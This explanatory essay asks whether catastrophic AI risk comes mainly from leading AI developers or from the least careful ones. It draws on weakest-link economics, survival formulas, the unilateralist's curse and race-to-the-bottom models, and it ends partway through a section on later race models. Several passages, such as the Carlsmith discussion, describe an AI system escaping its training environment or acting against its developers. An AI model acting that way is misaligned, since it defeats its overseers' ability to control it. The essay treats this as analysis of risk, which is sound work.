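# Does catastrophic AI risk come mainly from the leading developers or from the least careful ones?

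## What are the two views, and how do the risks of many developers add up?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an AI system causes, or helps someone cause, harm on the scale of mass death or a permanent loss of human control over society. A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems. Other developers, including smaller companies, universities and governments, reach the same capabilities later, and all of them vary in how careful they are. Some people who work on lowering the risk think most of it comes from the leading developers, while others think most of it comes from the most reckless developers who can do serious damage.

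The disagreement matters when choosing which safety research to do. Suppose a careful, well-funded developer has the best model in the world. It tests each new model for months and spends heavily on getting it to behave as intended. A second developer reaches the same capability some months later and does almost none of this. An independent research team has money for one project. It can work on an elaborate technique that only the careful developer has the staff and patience to use, or on a rough one that the reckless developer might use because it takes almost no money or effort.

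On one view, the team should build the cheap technique, because one failure anywhere is enough for a catastrophe and the careful developer's work on its own models doesn't make its rivals' models safer. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), a study of OpenAI's policy for handling dangerous models, points out that even if OpenAI dealt with every risk from its own systems, other developers might still deploy dangerous capabilities. On the opposing view, the team should build the elaborate technique, because the most dangerous capabilities appear first at the careful developer, before anybody has experience with them, and if a system escapes control there, it no longer matters how careful the rivals are.

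A *frontier leader* is a developer whose best model is at or near the highest capability reached so far. A *follower* reaches a given capability months or more after the leaders, and this delay is the *capability lag*. Some followers publish *open-weight models*, releasing the parameters so that anyone can run and modify the model. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), from a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put such models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

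The *least careful actor* is the developer that takes the fewest precautions among those able to cause a catastrophe, so a hobbyist who takes no precautions with a harmless model doesn't count. Followers aren't necessarily less careful than the leader. If the leader is the least careful actor, both views direct the research team to the same developer.

An *alignment method* is a technique for making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. *Safeguards* are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its output. Using either one usually means giving up some money, time or capability, and this loss is called the *safety tax*. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that a higher safety tax gives developers a stronger incentive to skip the method and proceed unsafely. Their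 extreme example is a proposal to build nothing more capable than the AI of 2010, which would be perfectly safe but which hardly anyone would adopt.

The dispute also covers two kinds of harm. *Misuse* is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, for instance by getting its help with a pathogen or a cyberattack. *Loss of control* is harm that an AI system causes by acting against its developer's intentions. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the 2026 edition of the Bengio report, lists malicious use as its own category and puts loss of control under malfunctions.

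Misuse and loss of control differ in how the risk is spread across developers. An attacker who wants to misuse AI can try many models, so if nine refuse to help and the tenth complies, the attacker uses the tenth. Kovenock and Roberson, in work on attack and defence, recall what the IRA told the British government after failing to kill Margaret Thatcher: "We only have to be lucky once." In loss of control, each developer runs its own risk with its own systems, and no adversary seeks out the worst developer. Things can first go wrong wherever a sufficiently capable system first exists.

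An early failure could happen in a leading developer's laboratory. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that a system under test could break out of its training environment and gain influence in the world without anyone deciding to release it. He also thinks failures before release are preferable to failures afterwards, other things equal, because developers watch and restrict a system more closely during testing. If the leader is also the most careful developer, an early failure there would happen under the best monitoring.

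### Minimum, maximum and sum

Economists call something a public good when nobody can be excluded from it and one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for others. Safety from an AI catastrophe fits this definition. It is a shared result of many people's efforts, and how those efforts combine is an open question.

The term "weakest link" entered economics through a story about a circular island where each inhabitant builds one stretch of the surrounding dike. The lowest stretch determines the water level at which the whole island floods, however high the other stretches are. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to his 1983 paper of the same name, wrote the rule as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is what person i contributes and X is what the community gets. *Weakest-link risk* is therefore risk that the worst performer in a group determines, whatever the others do.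 A *best-shot good* follows the maximum instead of the minimum, so the best performer determines the benefit, as with a discovery everyone can use. In the ordinary case, the contributions are added together and each counts the same.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian illustrates all three with a city under siege. If the strength of a single wall depends on the total labour that goes into it, efforts add up. If the wall varies in height and the enemy comes over at the lowest point, the city's safety depends on the height at that point. If there are several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters.

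He then works out how much effort self-interested agents will make. Two agents each choose an effort xᵢ at a cost of cᵢ per unit, and agent i gains vᵢ if the system holds. The chance that it holds is P(F), where F is the minimum, the maximum or the sum of the two efforts, and P rises with F at a diminishing rate. Each agent maximises P(F)·vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ.

When efforts add up, and also in the best-shot case, the agent with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the other free rides. Under the weakest-link rule, an agent will match the other's effort only up to the level it would have chosen for itself, because raising one stretch of a dike adds no protection while the next stretch is lower. Many outcomes are stable, but even in the best of them, effort is limited to what the agent with the *lowest* ratio of benefit to cost is willing to make. In the AI case, that agent is a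 developer that finds care burdensome or doesn't much mind the prospect of a catastrophe.

If agents differ in their costs, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more of them join, since the worst member of a large group is usually worse than the worst member of a small one. A system in which efforts add up becomes more reliable, because the best member of a large group is usually better. In this model, the damage to a weakest-link system comes entirely from differences in care, because if all the agents are identical, adding more of them changes nothing and the effort they choose is also the best for the group.

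The remedy also depends on how efforts combine. When efforts add up, Varian would fine whoever can reduce the chance of failure most cheaply. Under the weakest-link rule, such a fine doesn't work in general, so a court has to set a standard of due care and charge the costs of a failure to whoever fell below it. On this account, a regulator who thinks the leaders can reduce risk most cheaply would write a different law from one who worries about the least careful developers.

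The model is a limited guide to AI development because its agents gain only saved effort from carelessness, whereas an AI developer may also gain speed. Carlsmith considers the possibility that developers who invest less in alignment scale up faster, leaving the least cautious people with the most powerful systems. He counters that responsible developers also tend to have more resources and talent, and he warns that similar abstract stories apply to many industries, such as pharmaceuticals, that have not had a race to the bottom on safety.

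Real cases also tend to fall between the pure rules. Hirshleifer handles cases between the sum and the minimum by ranking contributions from smallest to largest and giving each a weight. Equal weights give the sum, putting all the weight on the smallest contribution gives the weakest link, and weights that shrink as contributions grow give the cases in between. Cornes (2007) calls situations "weaker-link" if their extreme form is the minimum and "better-shot" if it is the maximum. "Weaker-link" is often the better description for AI developers, because the careless follower counts for more than the careful leader, though the leader still counts.

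### One discovery, many users

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply all three rules to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Common standards for safety testing need contributions from many parties, just as the rules against ozone-destroying chemicals needed both the countries that made the chemicals and those that bought them. Unsafe development is a weakest-link case because, like a disease outbreak, it can endanger everyone wherever it happens. One team's breakthrough in a field such as formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, could benefit every developer.

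So alignment research can be a best-shot good while its application is a weakest-link one. If ten teams look for a way to keep a powerful system honest, and one finds it and publishes, the only loss from the other nine's failure is their time. But each developer has to apply the method to its own systems and bear its own safety tax, and a published technique doesn't make a model safer if its developer hasn't used it.

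Much of the talk about "solving alignment" doesn't distinguish between discovering a solution and applying it. Someone focused on discovery can rightly look to the strongest research groups, which are often at the frontier leaders, while someone focused on application can rightly look at the developer least likely to adopt any solution.

The discovery half has its own incentive problem. Laboratory experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) confirmed the theoretical prediction that free riding is least under the weakest-link rule and greatest under the best-shot rule. People have a strong reason to finish their own stretch of a dike if the lowest stretch determines whether everyone floods, but when the group needs only one success, they can wait for somebody else's. If AI developers behave like the subjects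 of these experiments, they will underinvest in alignment research that everyone can use. Blomquist and colleagues also expect this, because a company bears the full cost of its safety research and captures only part of the benefit. They allow an exception for what economists call a privileged group, an actor with enough resources and enough at stake to supply the good whatever the others do. Their examples are states, but a rich frontier developer that fears an accident in its own laboratory might be in a similar position.

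Followers may also not benefit from a leader's safety research, because the leader can keep a method secret or the method may need computing power or expertise they lack. Publishing the research can also be dangerous, because work that makes models easier to understand and oversee may also make them more capable. A careless follower could then build a better model without using the safety technique. The same authors call this the "safety-capability paradox". They also worry that calling AI safety a global public good spreads responsibility too widely, when a few leading developers and states have most of the power to act. This last objection is fair, but it concerns who should pay for safety, not whose failures are most likely.

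### The survival formula

"One failure is enough" sounds like the weakest-link rule. Taken literally, it gives something a little different. Let pᵢ be the chance that developer i causes a catastrophe during the period in question, counting all its models. If developers fail independently of one another, the chance S that none of them causes a catastrophe is the product of their separate chances of avoiding one:

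S = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

In an invented example, the leader has a risk of 5% and the follower a risk of 20%. (Nobody has measured such numbers.) Then S = 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. If the research team halves the leader's risk to 2.5%, S rises to 0.975 × 0.80 = 0.78. If it halves the follower's risk to 10%, S rises to 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, an increase almost five times as large.

The follower also limits what the leader can achieve. Even if the leader were perfectly safe, S would be only 0.80, and the weakest-link view is right about this limit. But the leader's 5% still adds to the total risk, and when risks are small, the total is close to their sum. Here the sum is 25% and the exact figure is 24%, because the sum counts twice the 1% chance that both developers fail.

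People seem to be bad at this sort of allocation. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths asked participants to divide a fixed budget among several independent existential risks and found that they spread it too evenly, giving too little to the risks with the lowest chance of survival. In one of their examples, raising a survival chance from 4% to 9% does more good than raising another from 40% to 80%, because 0.09 × 0.40 is larger than 0.04 × 0.80. In a discussion of the study, Elga accepted that the effect is modest when every survival chance is above 90%.

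It also matters whether a method removes a fraction of a developer's risk or a fixed number of percentage points. In the example, halving the follower's risk helps much more than halving the leader's, because the follower has more risk to halve. But removing one percentage point of risk raises S by 0.0080 for the leader and 0.0095 for the follower, which is only about 19% more. Anyone who argues that researchers should serve the follower because its risk is high is assuming that a reckless developer's risk is easy to cut by a given fraction. That may be true if the developer is skipping cheap and obvious precautions.

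Total risk rises quickly with the number of developers, even if all are equally careful. With ten developers who each carry a 5% risk, S is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. Adding identical agents did no harm in Varian's model, but each additional AI developer is another chance of failure. Carlsmith adds that once some developers can build dangerous systems, more and more will be able to, and a larger group will vary more in beliefs and motives. Some developers will be overconfident about their systems, and others will accept risks for profit or power. He also writes that many small failures by many systems could add up to a catastrophe, although no single one would have been enough. The product formula leaves that case out because it covers only catastrophes that one developer causes alone.

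The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because developers copy each other's techniques and build on the same published models. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of papers from AI safety and AI ethics, discusses the concern that AI agents with common components may have common weaknesses. It found only six papers that connect the two fields on the safety of many systems taken together. Carlsmith names the difficulty of alignment as a more basic source of correlation. If alignment is easy, most developers will manage it, and if it is very hard, careful ones may fail along with the rest.

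Correlated failures make a set of safety techniques less protective, but they make a catastrophe from at least one of many developers less likely, as long as each developer's own risk stays the same. Dung and Mai consider ten safety techniques that each fail with a probability of 0.1, in a system that fails only if all ten do. If the failures are independent, the system has a one in ten billion chance of failing. If the techniques all fail together, the chance is one in ten, the same as with a single technique. By contrast, if ten developers each have a 0.1 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 65% when their failures are independent and 10% when they fail together or not at all.

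In the two-developer example, suppose that whenever the leader's system fails, the follower's would have failed too. Then S is 0.80, and halving the leader's risk doesn't change it, while halving the follower's raises it to 0.90. The weakest-link rule holds exactly only in this situation. But correlation is also a reason to pursue a third kind of project, which repairs a flawed technique that both developers rely on. This lowers both risks at once, so the team doesn't have to choose which developer to design for.

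### The chance that the follower ever gets there

All of this assumes that the follower will one day be able to cause a catastrophe. It might not. The follower could run out of money or chips, a government could stop it, or the leader's own systems could by then protect the world against whatever the follower builds. Let q be the chance that the follower ever reaches a position to cause a catastrophe, given that the leader hasn't already caused one. The follower's *effective risk* is then q times its risk once it is in that position, and

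S = (1 − p_leader) × (1 − q × p_follower)

With the same invented risks of 5% and 20%, the results run as follows.

| q | Follower's effective risk | S at the start | S with the leader's risk halved | S with the follower's risk halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.760 | 0.780 | 0.855 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.855 | 0.878 | 0.903 |
| 0.25 | 5% | 0.903 | 0.926 | 0.926 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.912 | 0.936 | 0.931 |
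| 0.05 | 1% | 0.941 | 0.965 | 0.945 |

At q = 0.2 the follower is still four times as reckless as the leader, but its effective risk is only 4%, so halving the leader's risk reduces total risk more. Halving the follower's risk reduces it more once q exceeds 5/20 = 0.25, where the two effective risks are equal. The same threshold holds for any proportional cut. If the cut is instead one percentage point off either developer's own risk, the threshold is much higher, at about 0.87, because lowering the follower's risk only helps if the follower gets into position.

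Followers can add substantial risk as a group even if each has a low q. Suppose there are ten of them, each with a risk of 20% and a q of 0.2, and that they get into position independently. S falls to 0.63. Halving the leader's risk would raise S to 0.65, while a cheap method that halved the risk of all ten followers would raise it to 0.78. Assuming independence favors the weakest-link view here, since whatever keeps one follower out, such as a law or a shortage of chips, would probably keep out others as well.

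When the formula includes q, the dispute depends largely on the size of q, how much developers differ in care, and whether one developer's conduct changes another's.

The size of q depends on what a catastrophe requires as well as on how far followers lag behind the leader. If it requires only a fixed level of capability, followers who trail by less than a year will soon reach that level, and q is close to 1 unless somebody stops them. If it requires an advantage over everyone else's defences, followers may never have one, even if the leader does. Misuse looks more like the first case, because a model that can help make a weapon can still do so after a better model appears, although vaccines or patched software could reduce the harm. Loss of control is harder to classify, because much depends on how well more advanced systems controlled by others could contain a rogue one.

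The threshold is the leader's risk divided by the follower's, so it falls as the gap in care between them widens. A follower with a risk of 50% outweighs a leader with 5% once q exceeds 0.1. If the follower's risk is only 6%, q has to exceed 0.83. The leaders should therefore matter more to people who think all developers use inadequate methods, and that the careful ones are only slightly safer as a result, than to people who think good practice already works.

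The formula treats p_leader, p_follower and q as independent, but they may affect one another. *Collective Action Problems*, a chapter summary from an AI safety textbook, argues that making individual AI systems reliable is not enough because developers and states also react to one another. A careless rival could push the leader to take fewer precautions. In the invented example with q = 1, if this pressure raised the leader's risk from 5% to 8%, S would fall from 0.76 to about 0.74. According to *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, OpenAI's framework accounts for competition in a way that makes the company more willing to deploy dangerous capabilities.

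Influence can also run from the leader to the follower. Suppose the leader's new method halves the leader's risk, and the follower copies enough of it to cut its own risk from 20% to 18%. S rises to about 0.80, which nearly doubles the gain from designing for the leader. Copying would have to cut the follower's risk to about 12% to match the gain from a method that halves the follower's risk directly. If publishing the method also helps the follower build more capable systems, q rises, and some or all of the gain is lost.

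## Why does a group of well-meaning actors take more risks than most of them think wise?

The survival formula takes each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe as given. Part of that chance comes from developers who want to avoid harm but examine a new system and wrongly conclude that it is safe to release. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that a group is more likely to produce such a mistake than any one of its members, even if they all mean well.

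This problem, known as the *unilateralist's curse*, arises when any one of several agents can take a step that affects everyone without the others' permission. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives the example of scientists who accidentally create an airborne strain of HIV while working on a vaccine. Publishing the discovery might help people prepare a defence, or it might help somebody build a weapon. Most of the group want to keep it secret, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, so it gets out despite his colleagues' judgement.

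"The Unilateralist's Curse" also gives the real example of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people in the nineteenth century could have introduced them, and in 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin did. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

### Why the most optimistic estimate decides

In the model, N agents consider the same step, whose true value V* is negative if the step is harmful. Nobody knows V*. Each agent sees only V* plus a random error, which is independent of everyone else's and as likely to be too high as too low. Each agent acts if its own estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x, a single agent wrongly takes a harmful step with probability p = 1 − F(−V*). The probability that at least one of them does so is

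P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each agent independently has a 5% chance of taking a harmful step, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 23% with five agents and 64% with twenty. The risk grows even if the agents in larger groups are just as competent, because the outcome depends on the group's highest estimate of the step's value. The highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high, even when their average is about right. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of five estimates exceeds the truth by about 1.2 standard deviations on average, and the highest of twenty by about 1.9. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the person who most overestimates an item's value tends to win and overpay.

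The curse is strongest for close calls. If the harm is as large as one standard deviation of the error in the agents' estimates, each agent has a 16% chance of mistaking it for a benefit, and the chance that at least one acts is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five. If the harm is three times as large, the chance with five agents is less than 1%. An AI release with large benefits and a small, disputed chance of catastrophe is therefore a better example of the curse than one that looks disastrous to almost everyone.

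The group rarely makes the opposite mistake, because it misses a beneficial step only if every agent wrongly refuses. With five agents and a benefit of one standard deviation, that happens about once in 10,000 cases. The group is therefore biased towards action even though no individual member is.

Altruism doesn't help because the agents disagree about consequences, not goals. The one who takes the step sincerely believes it will do good. Caring more about the common good wouldn't make that estimate more accurate, but checking it might. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay on campaigning for the interests of AI systems, describes ten hypothetical organisations that each misjudge a difficult case 10% of the time. The chance that all ten avoid a harmful step is about 35%. If critics inside and outside each organisation cut its error rate to 3%, the chance rises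 to about 74%.

### What happens when the errors are correlated

Developers' misjudgements may be correlated, just as their accidents may be. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports a simulation of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Each adviser's judgement combines a part that all of them share with a part that is the adviser's own. When the two parts count equally, all 14 are wrong about 1.5% of the time, compared with about once in 20 million cases if the advisers were independent.

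The same statistical model can be applied to agents who each have a 5% chance of misjudging a harmful step.

| | Independent errors | Half-shared errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five agents errs | 23% | 17% | 5% |
| At least one of twenty agents errs | 64% | 34% | 5% |
| A majority of five agents errs | 0.1% | 2% | 5% |

As with accidents, correlation between agents' errors lowers the chance that at least one of them fails. But it also makes the other agents' opinions less useful as a check. Five agents voting on a harmful step would almost never approve it if their errors were independent. If they all had the same blind spot, they would approve it as often as any one of them would have taken it alone.

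### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose the *principle of conformity* as a remedy. It says that agents acting for the common good should become less willing to act alone, by enough that the group is no longer expected to act too often. They suggest three ways to do this.

One remedy is for the agents to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. This is often impractical, since the agents may not know who the others are. Sharing the evidence can also be the dangerous step itself, as it was for the vaccine scientists. Even fully informed people may still disagree.

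An agent who can't consult anyone can correct its own estimate by asking what the step is probably worth *given that this estimate is the highest in the group*, much as a sensible bidder offers less than an item seems to be worth. In the paper's example, steps are as likely to be good as bad and the errors are as large as the real differences in value. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, but the threshold should be 0.54 with two agents and 1 with four. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually make this correction, because people's ability to calculate is limited and the value of a real step can seldom be expressed as a single number.

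*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works through this reasoning with game theory. Suppose three agents are each right 75% of the time about a step that is equally likely to be good or bad, and one of them thinks it is good. Its choice matters only if the other two hold back, which, if they follow their own judgement, means they think the step is bad. Two opinions against one leave only a 25% chance that the step is good, so the agent should hold back too. But if everyone reasons this way, nobody acts whatever they believe, so the others' restraint is no longer evidence that the step is bad.

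Isolated agents can reduce the curse by acting on a favourable judgement only some of the time. With 15 agents of the same accuracy, the post puts the right frequency at about 15%. By its formulas, a harmful step then goes ahead about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if every agent follows its own judgement and about 2% if the agents decide by majority vote.

It is unclear whether real decision-makers are this clever. The post cites a study of federal auctions in which firms allowed for the winner's curse impressively well, but *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* cites evidence that people in fields such as AI research, medicine and law reason in ways that make the unilateralist's curse more likely.

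The remaining approach is for agents to keep their own opinions and let the group decide what they do. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that the tallest agent decides would work in their model, because tall agents aren't especially optimistic. They take three other rules more seriously:

- follow existing laws and customs that restrain people from acting alone;
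- hold a majority vote among those able to take the step;
- if a vote is impossible, act only if you think a majority would have approved.

Researchers have sometimes managed this kind of restraint. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The halt ended the next year, when a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines. National laws help less when a step has worldwide effects, because the country most in favour of the step can allow it whatever the others decide.

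A rule much weaker than a majority vote would also reduce the risk. If each agent had a 5% error rate and their errors were independent, requiring just one other agent to agree before anyone acted would cut the chance of a harmful step from 23% to about 2% with five agents, and from 64% to 26% with twenty.

It is less obvious who should vote. Some people cannot take a step because they thought it unwise and never developed the ability, so a vote limited to those who can take it favours the optimists. In AI, a vote among the companies building the most powerful systems would exclude everyone who had decided that nobody should build them. Bostrom and colleagues also consider excluding any agent that would ignore a vote it lost, which could exclude the developer that most worries the others.

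### Has acting alone mostly done good?

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, objects that many people have done good by defying those around them, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, and that a general principle in favour of conformity would slow progress further. It also argues that in areas that need special caution, such as weapons technology, the harms are well understood and altruists acting alone are a minor factor.

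Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They write that if one "backtests" the principle on history, it is not at all clear that following it would have done more good than harm. In an earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas admitted that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and called this "embarrassing for our argumentation".

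They offer two explanations of how the curse could be real and still have done good. First, scholars in the past may have been far too deferential, and the curse partly corrected for this. If so, removing the curse helps only where the excessive deference has gone, as they think it may have in modern science. Second, humanity may have been lucky. If the results of many innovations were correlated, pursuing them was something like making one large bet on science, and winning doesn't show that the bet was wise. They also suspect that people remember unilateral successes better than failures.

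The historical record is weak evidence about steps that could end in catastrophe, because a society destroyed by such a step would not be around to record it. Most of the famous rebels also fall outside the model of the unilateralist's curse. As one reply to the LessWrong post points out, Galileo and the Church had different values, whereas the curse concerns people who want the same thing.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the theory and asks how often it matters in practice. Societies already have institutions that catch individual mistakes. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on for testing, because the later stages of drug development exist to find such problems. He thinks the curse matters most where such protection is missing, as with small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated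 areas and new technologies, and he writes that future AI fits all three descriptions.

Armstrong also thinks large technology companies need to worry about the curse more than small ones. A large company can reach a huge number of people at once, and a popular product is hard to ban afterwards, while regulators can more easily stop a small company. For AI, this would be a reason to focus on the leading developers. But this reasoning holds only if regulators can undo a small developer's mistake, and they can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

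### How well the model fits AI developers

*The Unilateralist's Curse*, an explanatory post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the idea to an invented scenario about four real organisations, each able to deploy a system that could kill everyone. The research institute MIRI puts the chance that it would do so at 90%, Anthropic at 10%, OpenAI at 1% and DeepMind at 0.1%. Only DeepMind finds its own estimate acceptable, so it deploys the system, and the world ends. DeepMind meant no harm, and it may have misjudged the risk or simply been unlucky.

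N in the formula is the number of developers that have the capability in question. While a single leader has it, there is no curse, and the risk of a mistaken release is that leader's chance of error. The curse begins when followers catch up. By then they may have evidence that the model leaves out, because its agents decide without seeing what the others have done. If a leader has kept a system back for months on safety grounds, a follower that thinks a similar system is safe has a reason to doubt its judgment.

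The model also assumes that a step has the same value whoever takes it. That is roughly true of publishing dangerous information. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* warns that a single well-meaning scientist can release such information irreversibly. The assumption is less realistic for deploying an AI system, since a careful developer may be able to control a system that a careless one can't.

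No agent in the basic model is reckless. All the agents are equally accurate, and the one that makes the mistake has drawn an unlucky estimate. On its own, the unilateralist's curse is therefore a reason to worry about how many developers have a dangerous capability rather than about the least careful one in particular.

That changes if some developers test their systems less thoroughly and so have noisier estimates. Suppose a step is harmful, with V* = −1. A developer whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 would wrongly take it about 2% of the time, while one with a standard deviation of 2 would do so about 31% of the time. The second developer's mistakes are still honest, and cheap, reliable safety tests could prevent many of them. Such tests would do much less to restrain a developer that already understands the danger and accepts it for profit.

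Competitive pressure is different from the unilateralist's curse, although *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the same name for a race in which developers hurry because they fear that a less safe rival will win. In the original model of the curse, there is no prize for being first, and an agent that thinks a step is harmful doesn't take it.

Mistaken judgement and competitive pressure can be hard to separate in practice. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out he feared that Germany was building a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. Better information might have kept Rotblat silent, but it wouldn't slow a developer whose rival really is about to overtake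 it.

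## How do careless rivals change what the leader does?

Fear of a rival can make a developer knowingly take risks, so a careless follower could raise the total risk without causing an accident itself. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) try to quantify this effect in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

### A race in which safety costs speed

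In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

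A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the *enmity* between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Abandoning all precautions adds one point to a team's score, which matters much more if capabilities range from 0 to 1 than if they range from 0 to 10.

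Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

Suppose nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, rather than letting an equally safe rival win, is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains εse/µ. But with probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster for nothing, which costs it ε/n on average. The gain and the cost are equal when s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is

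1 − µ/(en) if µ < en, and 0 otherwise.

If each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's, strong teams can afford more care than weak ones. A team wins if all n − 1 others are weaker, which has probability (x/µ)^(n−1). Lowering s improves its chances in the same way as a little extra capability would. Balancing this gain against the added risk gives se(n − 1) = x(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is s = x/K, where K = en − e + 1, up to the maximum of 1. The winner's capability has density nx^(n−1)/µ^n, and averaging 1 − s over it gives a chance of disaster of

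1 − nµ/((n + 1)K) if µ < K, and K^n/((n + 1)µ^n) otherwise.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the two strongest teams matters. Say the leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then win and get about s − Δ, whereas it gets s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if the gap is larger than e, and it always wins. The gap has density n(µ − Δ)^(n−1)/µ^n, and averaging over it gives

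1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e, and 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n) otherwise.

For µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster.

| | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Each team knows its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone knows everything | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

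Nobody can measure µ or e for real developers, so the percentages mean little on their own. The comparisons are more useful. Less enmity always lowers the risk, and ignorance is always the safest condition because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind doesn't know whether cutting corners would help.

More teams usually raise the risk. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field. With µ = 10 and e = 1, going from two teams to five then lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. If every team knows every team's capability, the same change raises the risk from 10% to 22%, because a large field is more likely to contain a close second.

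### How the follower makes the leader dangerous

Only the winner's safety counts in this model. When capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, so the leader causes every disaster. Yet it would choose complete safety if it had no rivals. With e = 1, the leader's risk of causing a disaster rises from 20% to 80% as its lead shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2.

Someone who counted accidents in this imaginary world would conclude that all the danger lies with the leaders, even though pressure from the followers led them to take such chances. The race to the bottom therefore connects the two views, because pressure from followers can cause a disaster at a leading developer.

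Every team in the model has the same preferences, so no follower is reckless by nature. But it is simple to add one that is. Suppose e = 0.5 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. Against a follower like itself, the leader chooses a safety of 0.6. Now suppose the follower doesn't mind a disaster and takes no precautions. The leader can win only if it cuts its safety to 0.3, which raises its risk from 40% to 70%. This is the right choice, because a disaster is certain if the follower wins. The leader could then honestly claim that its haste made the world safer, but it would also have a reason to exaggerate how reckless its rival was.

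The model also applies to the research team's choice between a simple safety method and an elaborate one. Suppose complete safety lowers a team's score by t points instead of one, so that t is the safety tax. With public capabilities and e = 1, the leader's safety becomes Δ/t, so halving the tax doubles the leader's safety, up to the maximum. With two teams and µ = 2, cutting t from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%, even if the follower never adopts the method. People usually argue for low-tax methods with careless developers in mind, but a leader under pressure benefits from them too. Armstrong and colleagues similarly suggest steering research towards approaches where risk-taking brings little advantage.

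Racing may also make a developer's safety tests less useful. As *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out, a warning from a test helps only if the developer is willing to hold the system back, and competition weakens that willingness. Faster progress also leaves less time to use each generation of systems for safety research before more capable ones arrive.

### What later models change

In the original race the highest score always wins, but real research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker side win sometimes. If two states have net performance kᵢ and kⱼ after paying for safety, state i wins with probability

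1/(1 + exp(−m(kᵢ − kⱼ))).

The number m is the *decisiveness* of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 73% if m is 10 and 99% if m is 50. If m is very large, the model becomes the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

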